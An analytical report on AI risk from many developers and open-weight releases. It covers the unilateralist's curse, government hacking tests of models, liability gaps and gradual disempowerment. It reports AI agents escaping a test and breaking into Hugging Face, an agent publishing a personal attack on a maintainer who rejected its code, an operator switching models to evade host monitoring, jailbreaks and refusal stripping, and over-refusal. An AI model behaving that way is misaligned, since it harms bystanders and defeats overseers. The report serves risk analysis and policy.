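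Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that people more willing to take risks would play less safely. The results supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the strongest was imitation. When a player was level with an opponent and had just played safe, the player's odds of playing unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played unsafe as if the opponent had played safe.

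The experiment gives weaker evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that laggards are the careless ones, than for the idea that carelessness spreads from one rival to another. When both players had just played safe, each step of lead was associated with roughly a quarter lower odds of an unsafe choice, so players who were behind took more risks. This result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). When a player had just played unsafe against a safe opponent, a lead was associated with slightly more risk-taking. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI disaster would hurt everyone.

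*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) extended the game to three, four and five players, but the players were AI models. Over 180 races, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16 per cent of the time with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five. The figures for GPT-5.4-nano were 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Neither model's rate rose steadily with group size. The payoffs also changed with group size, so Pham and colleagues do not claim to have isolated the effect of adding players.

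Such models may also not understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested one that recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time. A better test would put people in groups of different sizes and make them share one risk of disaster.

### The unilateralist's curse

A race needs selfish competitors, but Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) argue in *The Unilateralist's Curse* that a larger number of actors can be dangerous even when they all want the best for the world. One of their examples is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. Many people could have released wild rabbits there, and it took only one to affect the whole continent. Nobody did so for decades, until in 1859 the most optimistic of them, a landowner named Thomas Austin, released a dozen or two. He expected them to do little harm, but their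 descendants ruined large areas of farmland.

Suppose that an action, such as releasing a model's weights, would do more harm than good. *N* developers could each take it, and each has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it beneficial. If they judge independently, the chance that all of them hold back is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If each developer independently has a 1 per cent chance of making the mistake, the chance that at least one makes it is about 5 per cent with 5 developers and 63 per cent with 100. The risk is much higher when the decision is closer. If the true value of the action is one unit below zero, and developers' estimates vary around it with a standard deviation of one unit, each developer has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly judging the action to be worthwhile. With four developers, the chance that at least one makes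 this mistake is about 50 per cent.

*N* is the number of developers who could take a given step. About half a dozen follower labs can publish weights close to the frontier, so at *p* = 1 per cent there is a 6 per cent chance that at least one of them makes a mistake. But each lab faces the decision again with every new model. After ten rounds, the six labs have made 60 decisions, and the probability of at least one mistake is 45 per cent. For steps that take less skill, such as stripping the refusals out of a downloaded model, *N* runs into the thousands and somebody is practically certain to go ahead.

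### Can developers correct for it?

A rational developer would notice the problem and demand stronger evidence before a release than it would if it were alone. Its decision to release matters only if everyone else has held back, and if they have, they probably saw something wrong. Bostrom and colleagues make this point themselves and calculate how cautious each developer should be. In their example, two developers should each act only if they estimate the benefit to be at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With four developers, the threshold rises to one standard deviation.

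The correction helps a good deal but leaves a large risk. Suppose that 15 developers each judge correctly 75 per cent of the time whether a release is harmful, that harmful and harmless releases are equally likely beforehand, and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If they all follow their own judgement, at least one of them releases a harmful model 99 per cent of the time. If they all reason strategically, a developer who favours release goes ahead only about 15 per cent of the time. It can't always hold back, because if every developer did that, the absence of a release would no longer be evidence of anything. The chance that a harmful model is released falls to 43 per cent, and adding more developers barely changes it. A majority vote would reduce it to 1.7 per cent.

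The unilateralist's curse does not make disaster inevitable for a large group of thoughtful developers, but they would do far better to decide together. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can follow the strategic reasoning in practice. It is even harder for AI labs, because a closed lab may keep its weights private to make money, so a rival can infer little from that choice about whether release is safe.

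The formula also assumes that developers make their mistakes independently, but real ones read the same papers and run many of the same tests. If they all share one judgement, the risk is just *p*, however many there are. If there is an even chance that they share one judgement, and they otherwise judge independently, the risk for 100 developers at *p* = 1 per cent is about 32 per cent, half the original figure. However, a majority vote cannot correct a mistake that every developer makes.

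Developers also differ in how careful they are. If nine labs each have a 0.1 per cent chance of a bad release and a tenth lab has a 30 per cent chance, the chance of at least one bad release is 31 per cent, nearly all of it due to the tenth lab. Adding ninety more careful labs would raise this to about 37 per cent, while adding a second careless one instead would raise it to 51 per cent. A regulator with a small staff should therefore care less about the total number of labs than about finding the few that are unusually willing to take large risks.

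### Deferring to others, and its price

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could each act alone instead share information, take a vote or defer to existing laws. They see a difficulty with relying on laws, and it applies directly to AI. If every developer obeys its own government, then countries are acting alone instead of developers, and the most permissive country decides for all of them.

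Proponents of deferring to one's peers acknowledge that this rule would have required Galileo to keep quiet about the Earth's motion, and Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, to defer to colleagues with the same security clearance. Deference also strengthens groups that already hold power. If only those who can build a frontier model get a vote on releasing one, a few companies will decide a question that affects everyone else.

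The curse also works in reverse when every member of a group can veto a project. The most pessimistic member then decides, and the group blocks too many good projects. A licensing system that requires five agencies to approve a model could make this mistake as easily as five independent labs could release a model that should have been held back.

Bostrom's later work also considers people who do not mean well. His vulnerable world hypothesis compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may contain a black one, a technology that almost certainly destroys the civilisation that discovers it. His standard example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from simple materials. He argues that such a discovery would be fatal as long as states can't reliably prevent individuals from acting, the world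 can't solve its most serious coordination problems, and some people are willing to cause mass destruction.

If the urn contains such a technology, the number of people who can use it matters more than the number of labs. Once several million people had it, there would probably be a disaster even if only one in a million wanted to cause one. But nobody knows whether advanced AI, or anything it helps to invent, is a black ball. Bostrom discusses very extensive surveillance and much stronger global government as protection, but these would also be dangerous.

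### Does the danger lie with the leaders?

Some people who take the risk of losing control of AI seriously think the number of developers has little effect on it. A system that can outwit its makers will presumably appear first at one of the three companies that currently have the most capable systems. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* points out that nobody, including the big companies, yet knows how to align AI, meaning to make its goals reliably match what people intend, so hobbyists would not be undermining a working solution.

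The essay adds that even if the leaders did solve it, they would have about six months before a dangerous open-weight model caught up. They could use that time to warn people and prepare, and their own more capable systems would help with the defence afterwards. The writer opposed OpenAI's original plan to be open at a time when it seemed that AI might consist of clever algorithms that could leak, and anyone with a copy might have become a frontier lab. In practice, someone who downloads a model can use it but lacks the compute to improve it much.

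The incidents so far fit this view. The systems that broke into Hugging Face and other outside organisations during tests came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, not from followers or small startups. But journalists and evaluators watch the leaders most closely, and a less visible lab might not notice such an escape or might not disclose it.

The main reply is that a danger remains after the leading labs have got through it safely, because half a dozen followers will train systems of similar ability within months, usually with fewer safety staff and less outside scrutiny. Many of the leaders' precautions also work only on models they host themselves. Even if Anthropic learned how to contain a risky system, someone else running a private copy of a similar one would have no obligation to contain it.

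How much the number of developers matters depends partly on where the danger comes from. Gan distinguishes the hazard of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows from the hazard of using a model of a given ability. Leading developers face most of the unknowns first, and followers can learn from them if they publish what went wrong. The hazard from use lasts as long as anyone runs such a system, and it grows with the number of people who run one carelessly.

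Suppose the leading developer has a 2 per cent chance of losing control when it reaches some new level of ability, and six followers later reach the same level. If the leader's warnings cut each follower's risk to 0.2 per cent, the chance that at least one of the seven loses control is 3.2 per cent, most of it from the leader. If the followers learn nothing and each run the same 2 per cent risk, the chance is 13 per cent. If they take fewer precautions and each run a 4 per cent risk, it is 23 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show that both sides could be right about different cases, because the leader accounts for most of the danger only when its lessons spread quickly.

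The six-month head start therefore helps only if somebody uses it. Astral Codex Ten expects governments to act only after a first serious attack with open-weight AI, and thinks this will usually be soon enough to deal with criminal misuse. It does not think waiting would work for a superintelligent AI, which would try to give no warning before it was ready. Close supervision of three companies could deal with the earliest version of that threat, but by the following year a regulator would also need the cooperation of the follower labs, most of which are in China.

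## How much harm do freely available models make possible?

How much danger a follower lab adds by publishing its weights depends on the release's marginal risk, which is the risk beyond what web search, older software and closed models already pose. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out a method for assessing it. An assessor first describes a specific threat, then works out how much harm it causes without open models and how well existing defences limit it. The assessor next looks for evidence of what the open model adds, asks how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions behind the answer.

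The harm an open model adds can depend heavily on defences. Suppose criminals run 10,000 phishing campaigns a year and email filters stop 95 per cent of them, so 500 get through. If an open model lets the criminals run twice as many campaigns and the filters work as well as before, 1,000 get through. If the model also writes messages that are harder to spot, and the filters stop only 90 per cent, 2,000 get through.

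Kapoor and colleagues found that most studies of open-model misuse had skipped some of these steps, so there was too little evidence to say how much risk the models added. They worked through two cases themselves and judged the marginal risk to be low for automated discovery of software flaws and considerable for fake sexual images of real people.

The method can mislead when releases come quickly. If ten models in a row each raise the risk by 10 per cent over the one before, an assessor could call every release a small step even though together they raised the risk 2.6-fold. Comparing each model with what was possible on a fixed date avoids this, though people will disagree about which date to choose.

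### Harm that has already happened

The clearest damage so far comes from image models. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, searched one dark-web forum and found nearly 3,000 AI-made images of child sexual abuse that broke UK law. It warned that offenders could download everything they needed and work offline, where nobody could detect them. A company running the same model on its own servers could have blocked the requests.

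Documented cyberattacks with open-weight language models are fewer and less impressive. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described a malicious program called LameHug, which attackers had emailed to government officials. Once on a computer, it used one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models to write commands for collecting information and documents. The team linked the program, with moderate confidence, to the Russian hacking group APT28. Any competent programmer could have written the commands, so the model probably added little. The program also reached Qwen through Hugging Face's servers, so a host could have cut off its access.

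A month later the security company ESET announced what it believed was the first AI-powered ransomware, which used an open-weight OpenAI model. The ransomware turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University.

A far more ambitious campaign used a closed model. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, with the AI doing most of the work, and that a few of the attacks had succeeded. Anthropic noticed the activity and banned the accounts. If the group had run its own copy of an open-weight model, no host could have noticed. The public record therefore probably understates the misuse of open weights, but nobody knows by how much.

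Cyberattacks overall had not surged by autumn 2026. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reported in September that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June without a comparable rise in attacks. Officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) still saw no such rise in early November, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). This is some evidence against the more alarming predictions, but the strongest open-weight models had been available for only a few months, and victims can take a long time to discover a break-in.

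### What Kimi K3 could do in tests

Tests can reveal an ability before anyone uses it to cause harm. In July 2026 the British and American government institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test was ExploitBench, Carnegie Mellon University's set of 41 Chrome flaws. A model earns credit for each stage it reaches, from triggering a crash to running any code it chooses, which amounts to taking over the target. The other was AISI's "The Last Ones", a 32-step network attack.

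| | ExploitBench score | Full takeovers (of 41) | Average network steps (of 32) | Complete network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24% | 0 | 11 | None reported |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | 0 | 17 | 1 in 10 attempts |
| Leading US models | 76% | 20 | 28.5 | 6 or 7 in 10 for the best |

*Results from UK AISI and CAISI, with the leading models' ExploitBench score and GLM-5.2's takeovers from The Decoder.*

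Kimi K3 was well behind at building exploits. It often got through the early stages but never achieved a takeover in 41 attempts, so its true success rate on flaws like these is unlikely to be above 7 per cent. It did better on the network, where it completed the whole attack once. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if somebody directed it to and gave it initial access.

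One success in ten may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt is independent, 22 attempts give a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. That figure overstates the attacker's chances on a real network, though, because the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. In practice, the first few failures might alert somebody. The simulated network was also deliberately built with a path for the attacker to find.

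Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. The institutes had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but customers use versions with those safeguards on. The table therefore compares what the models can do rather than what a criminal could get from them. For somebody without special access, a weaker model that always helps can add more risk than a stronger one that usually refuses.

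These were preliminary results from two tests, and a newer model soon did better. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, compares Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5. On a small company network called Doing Life, which had stronger security than the earlier one, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. These are too few attempts to show which model is better. K3.1 Pro never refused, and AISI did not have to modify it or trick it into helping.

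Each successful attack with K3.1 Pro cost about $42, less than a security consultant charges for an hour. Kapoor and colleagues' judgement that open models added little risk in this area was reasonable in 2024, but it is out of date. Open-weight models can now carry out long attacks that used to need a skilled person, at least against small networks that nobody is watching.

### What a laboratory trial found about biology

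The biological evidence is harder to interpret because a written plan is far from a working pathogen. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. It found that non-experts who used leading models to write a procedure for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with those who used only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). For example, if one in ten people would succeed using only the internet, about one in three would succeed with AI.

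In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues tested whether such help carries over to practical work. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices in a real laboratory to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants attempted harmless tasks that together resembled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic material. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core set of tasks, against 6.6 per cent of the internet group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

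The trial compares AI with what people could already do, which is the right comparison for assessing marginal risk. It is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists. But AI may still have had a smaller effect, because the AI group did better on four of the five tasks. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group (p = 0.059). Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

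So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6 per cent, researchers would need roughly 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as took part.

The result also doesn't settle the question for later models. The best models have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025, and downloadable models had caught up with some of that summer's leaders by early 2026, when Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 on Epoch's general index. People have also had longer to learn how to use AI. Someone with a biology degree might gain more than a novice, because they could recognise bad advice and already have the manual skills.

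The harm may also be limited because an attacker would still have to obtain materials, make enough of the pathogen and spread it, all without being caught. Many companies that make DNA to order screen their customers and the sequences they request. Policymakers would learn much more from a new trial with 2026 models, more participants and some trained biologists than from another set of written questions. Until somebody runs such a trial, the biological danger from open weights is mostly a forecast, though a serious one because a single successful attack could kill so many people.

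### What happened when testers asked GLM-5.2

A model with dangerous abilities might still be safe to publish if it refuses dangerous requests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it in 2026, which covered offensive hacking and biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. SaferAI estimated that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in ability.

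Refusing everything would also do harm. Security staff need to study attacks, and biologists study viruses to make vaccines, so some of the requests Opus turned down might have come from people with good reasons. But a model that refuses nothing does nothing to separate these people from criminals. Z.ai had published no safety framework for its model.

Better refusals would not have solved the problem, because anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove its refusals. CAISI tested how well GLM-5.2 resisted manipulative prompts, but warned that people who host the model themselves can do this. When AISI tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused a task, but this hardly hindered the testers.

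Closed models also have weaknesses. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of prompts that broadly defeated the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. But the time experts needed to get past the safeguards for some kinds of request differed by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart. The developer of a closed model can also fix a weakness once somebody reports it. The marginal risk of an open release therefore grows as developers get better at protecting closed models.

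Users can remove an open-weight model's refusals, so a fair test should measure what the model can do without them. OpenAI did this before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. The resulting model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. It was at most slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, and OpenAI went ahead and released gpt-oss. The study is a good example of a marginal risk assessment, but its baseline rises with every release by a less careful lab.

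### Safeguards that last longer

Researchers have had more success by leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model than by teaching it to refuse. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after filtering out text that could help somebody make a biological weapon. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training and caused no measurable loss of other abilities. The filtered models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. Earlier methods, which developers apply after the main training, failed after less than a tenth as much of this further training.

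That is a large improvement, but 300 million tokens is not much for a determined group. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model of this size on that many tokens takes about 10¹⁹ operations, or about nine hours on one H100. The models could also still use dangerous information if a user supplied it in the question or connected them to a search tool. And they were much smaller than GLM-5.3, which has 320 billion parameters. A larger model might infer some of the removed information from the material that remained.

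Other experiments have had mixed results. Anthropic reported in 2025 that filtering training data cut a model's advantage over guessing by a third on questions about weapons of mass destruction. The Arc Institute left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data for Evo 2, an open model of genetic sequences. In *Open-Weight Genome Language Model Safeguards* (2025), Black and colleagues restored some of the missing ability with further training.

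Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. Most people never need detailed knowledge of how to enhance a pathogen, so a developer can remove it without making the product much worse. Hacking skill is much harder to separate from ordinary programming, since finding a flaw takes the same understanding of code as fixing one. Filtering out everything useful to a hacker would leave the model a poor coding assistant.

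The alternative is to train a model so that its refusals survive tampering. Some early methods looked strong in their inventors' tests, but *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that small changes to those tests could make the protection fail. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a common set of tests and applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models. One defence, Triplet, did better than other methods of its type. Common tests should at least make it harder for developers to advertise safeguards that stop only the attacks their own staff thought of.

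For now, these methods can make misuse harder, most clearly in biology. They will reduce the overall risk much less if only some labs adopt them, because a person who finds one model unhelpful can download another.

### A forecast from GPT-6.2 Astra

Tests on the hardest network AISI has built offer a way to estimate when more serious hacking ability will be available to everyone. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security than earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 runs, at a median time of 15.4 hours and cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs, at a median of 42.6 hours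 and $429, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind on hacking, as AISI measured, one with similar ability will appear between mid-March and mid-June 2027. At the same cost per attack, somebody with $10,000 could then run about 60 such attacks, and no company could stop them by closing their account.

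The same method would have worked fairly well earlier in 2026. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps. Based on the same lag, an open-weight model should have matched it between August and November. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in July but averaged only 17 steps, so it had not quite caught up. By November anyone could download K3.1 Pro, which matched Anthropic's later Mythos 5 on newer networks.

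**Why it could come sooner.** If the count starts from the release of GPT-6 Astra, which was already out in October, a model that can do the job at a higher cost would arrive about a month earlier. The lag on hacking shrank between 2025 and 2026, and it could shrink again. AISI says its tests probably understate slightly what open-weight models can do, because its staff did not try to get the best out of them. Theft of a leading model's weights could cut the lag to almost nothing.

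Followers could take longer to catch up because the jump in ability was unusually large. K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 both failed to compromise Zero Energy, so a follower would have to go from no successes to near-certain success within months. Barry's longer estimate of the lag, six to seven months, would narrow the dates to between mid-May and mid-June. American export controls on chips and Anthropic's defences against distillation might slow the followers further.

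A follower could also build such a model and keep the weights to itself. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then let selected security partners evaluate the model and released it under a licence with few restrictions, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes. A lab that delays one model by two weeks might delay the next for much longer. However, several labs could reach this level at about the same time, and a model this capable would become freely available if even one of them published its weights.

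Even a correct date would not show when attacks will rise. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI had turned off the model's hacking safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. An alert team might notice an intruder during 15 hours of activity. The safeguards matter less to the forecast because users of an open-weight copy could remove them.

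Martin reports that the NCSC expects open-weight models to match the closed frontier of late 2026 in 2027. Martin also reports that its chief executive, Richard Horne, has warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents within months, because AI can find and exploit old weaknesses on a far larger scale. Attackers do not have to wait for a model that can compromise the Zero Energy network, because K3.1 Pro is already available to use against the many small organisations with weaker defences.

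## Who answers for decisions made by systems from unsupervised developers?

AI can also do harm that nobody intends, when someone delegates a decision to a system and it makes a bad one. Suppose a landlord uses an AI agent to screen applicants for a flat, and the agent rejects a nurse after confusing her with someone who owes rent. A Chinese lab trained the underlying model and published its weights. A developer known only by a pseudonym fine-tuned a copy on financial records, an American company hosts that version, and a startup built the screening agent on top of it. The nurse may not know that software made the decision.

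| Party | What it controls | Why a claim against it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Lab that trained the model | Training and original safeguards | It is abroad, and somebody else altered the model |
| Modifier | Fine-tuning | Nobody knows who it is |
| Host | Servers and their logs | It did not know what the answers were for |
| Startup that built the agent | Instructions, tools and checks | It has gone bankrupt |
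| Landlord | Whether to rely on the agent | It may blame the startup, but it is nearby and chose to use the agent |

The landlord is the easiest to hold responsible, and a court could order it to pay without working out who caused the mistake. But if the fine-tuning is at fault, the landlord can't correct the problem, and every other business that uses the same version has it too.

Compensating the nurse is therefore much easier than explaining what went wrong. Suppose each of the five parties independently has an 80 per cent chance of being within an investigator's reach and having both records and money. If the law lets the nurse recover her whole loss from any one of them, she will almost certainly get it, because the chance that none of them meets these conditions is 0.03 per cent. But the investigator has only a 33 per cent chance of obtaining records from all five.

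When someone anonymously modifies a model, investigators have nobody to question, although they may still be able to test the altered weights. They can at least contact a foreign lab, and bad publicity or the loss of a market may persuade it to cooperate, but a court order against it is hard to enforce. If a startup goes bankrupt, its records and engineers may remain available for a while, but its money may be gone.

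Even developers within a court's reach may avoid liability. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that negligence may be difficult to prove when an agent's behaviour was hard to foresee. A developer might also argue that a user who got round its safeguards broke the chain of causation between its work and the harm. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), a paper on AI legal advice, adds that many providers limit their liability in their terms of service. The nurse never agreed to such terms, but the landlord may have, in which case it might be unable to recover from the startup what it paid her.

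### What developers disclose about their agents

A careful landlord who looked for an agent's published safety tests before buying it would often find none. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched public sources for eight kinds of safety information on each of 30 prominent agents available at the end of 2025, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. They found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. For 25 agents, the developer disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and for 23 there was no information about testing by outsiders. Workflow agents sold to businesses had the largest share of missing entries, at 66 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for chat agents.

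The best-documented agents came from the largest companies. Claude Code was the only one with information in all eight categories, while the agents from Moonshot and Manus had information in one each. Only four agents had safety documents about the agent itself. Tests of the underlying model are a poor substitute, because much of the danger comes from the tools and permissions added later. Staufer and colleagues point out that a company providing an agent-building platform can't anticipate every use, and the business using the platform can't inspect the model.

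Many agents are also hard to identify from outside. For 21 of the 30, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with an AI. Six agents sent websites the same sort of identification that an ordinary Chrome browser sends. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a website confirm where they came from.

These counts cover only what developers make public, and some firms may run tests they never publish. The index also favours popular agents and prominent or billion-dollar companies. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) used broader criteria a year earlier in *The AI Agent Index* and also found little information about safety. Obscure developers probably disclose no more than famous ones, but nobody has made a proper count.

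### An agent whose operator stayed anonymous

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the library, rejected the change. The agent's account then published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him personally. Shambaugh describes what followed in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, published on The Shamblog.

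The operator later came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment. The operator said they had not ordered the attack or read the post beforehand, and had mostly sent the agent replies of five to ten words. The agent's standing instructions included "Don't stand down" and a line calling it a programming god, but no trick for bypassing a model's safeguards. Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a person was only pretending to be an agent.

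The operator had switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. This weakened one of the main safety advantages of closed models, the host's ability to watch an agent, and the operator didn't need a private copy of a model to do it. The operator also kept the agent running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh could only ask for the agent to be shut down. Its account went quiet, but nobody has publicly taken responsibility under their own name.

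The July break-in at Hugging Face was far more serious, but it was clear whom to question. OpenAI admitted that its agents had escaped from a test and used stolen credentials to get in. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI brought in METR to investigate and METR published a detailed report in late August.

### When a firm cannot pay for the harm

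Even if a court can find the developer and prove its fault, the developer may be "judgment-proof", which *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) defines as lacking the assets to compensate victims fully. Liability is then also a weaker deterrent, because a firm has less reason to prevent harm that it could never pay for.

If a firm's agent has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage, the expected harm is $1 million a year. But if the firm has only $30 million in assets, a court can't take more than that, so the firm's own expected loss is $30,000. A testing programme that costs $200,000 a year and halves the risk would prevent $500,000 of expected harm. It would save the firm only $15,000, so the firm has no financial reason to pay for it. A company with more than $1 billion in assets would save the full $500,000.

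More generally, if a precaution reduces the probability of harm by Δ*p*, a purely self-interested firm will spend at most

Δ*p* × min(*A*, *H*),

where *A* is the firm's assets and *H* is the harm. A stricter liability rule, such as the one in the SAFE AI Act draft, makes it easier to win a case but does not increase *A*.

Software makes the mismatch worse because a tiny firm can serve many people. If an AI legal adviser has 10,000 customers and repeats one error that costs each of them $5,000, its developer owes $50 million. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* describes this danger in early-stage companies with little money. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports strong evidence of the effect from studies of environmental damage.

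Some small developers have more to lose than their current assets suggest. If the founders of a startup with $30 million in the bank expect it to be worth $500 million, they would lose that prospect too in a disaster, so they may be quite careful. Such prospects would restrain the best-funded neolabs more than a failing company or a group of volunteers. No company could pay for a disaster that caused tens of trillions of dollars in damage, so even the largest labs are judgment-proof against the worst outcomes.

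### What happened when Character.AI failed

Character.AI, whose service lets people chat with AI characters, was a well-known developer. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that American states and foreign regulators were investigating it, and that families were suing it, alleging that its chatbots had pushed children to suicide and self-harm. If these families struggle to recover anything, the victims of a hidden developer will probably find it even harder.

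Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had more than $50 million in debts and blamed high development costs, while CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) quotes its chief executive on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Disney won certain assets, mainly a licence to some of the company's intellectual property, for $20 million. A company called Smirks and Pangs won the platform, brand and models with a bid worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. The two buyers would therefore pay at most about $45 million in cash, less than the company's debts.

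The claims would stay with the old company. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) explains that the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as American bankruptcy law can allow. The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed in November also requires a court order stating that the buyer is not liable for anything that passed between users and the chatbots before the sale. The families could still seek a share of the proceeds, but the costs of the bankruptcy case and any secured loans would normally be paid first. They might recover more from an insurer or another defendant, if there is one.

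Character.AI's users and their data would mostly move to the buyer. The company says that adults will keep their accounts and chat histories, that no data from under-18s will move, and that the buyer will maintain its safety and privacy standards. Attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia had asked for nine conditions on the sale, but Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026) found none of them in the company's standard form contract of early November. The signed contract added promises from Character.AI about consent, age checks and regulators. However, according to Rijo's *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026), these promises lapse when the sale closes, and the buyer commits itself to no privacy or safety rules afterwards.

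In early December the sale still needed the court's approval, and a hearing was scheduled for 7 and 8 December. The process at least gave the states and other interested parties a deadline for objections and a judge to hear them. If a pseudonymous developer abandoned an open-weight model, there would be no hearing, and everyone who had downloaded the model could keep using it.

### Losing influence a little at a time

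Institutions could also lose control of their decisions even if every developer involved remained solvent and easy to find. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that this could eventually cause an existential catastrophe, even without a sudden breakthrough or hostile AI.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the fact that institutions have always needed people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so people can push back by quitting, striking or refusing to cooperate. If AI can do more of this work at lower cost, they argue, institutions that delegate to it will outcompete those that don't, and people will lose influence because they have less to withhold. Losing influence in one area also makes it harder to resist in others. For example, companies that no longer depend on workers could use their wealth to lobby a government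 that no longer depends on taxing wages. Critch and Russell's story of automated firms describes a similar process in the economy, and Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to governments and culture.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume technological progress will continue without interruption while people gradually lose power. Frontier AI depends on chip factories, power grids and investors, which all depend on working institutions, so severe social disruption might slow AI progress before people lose control permanently.
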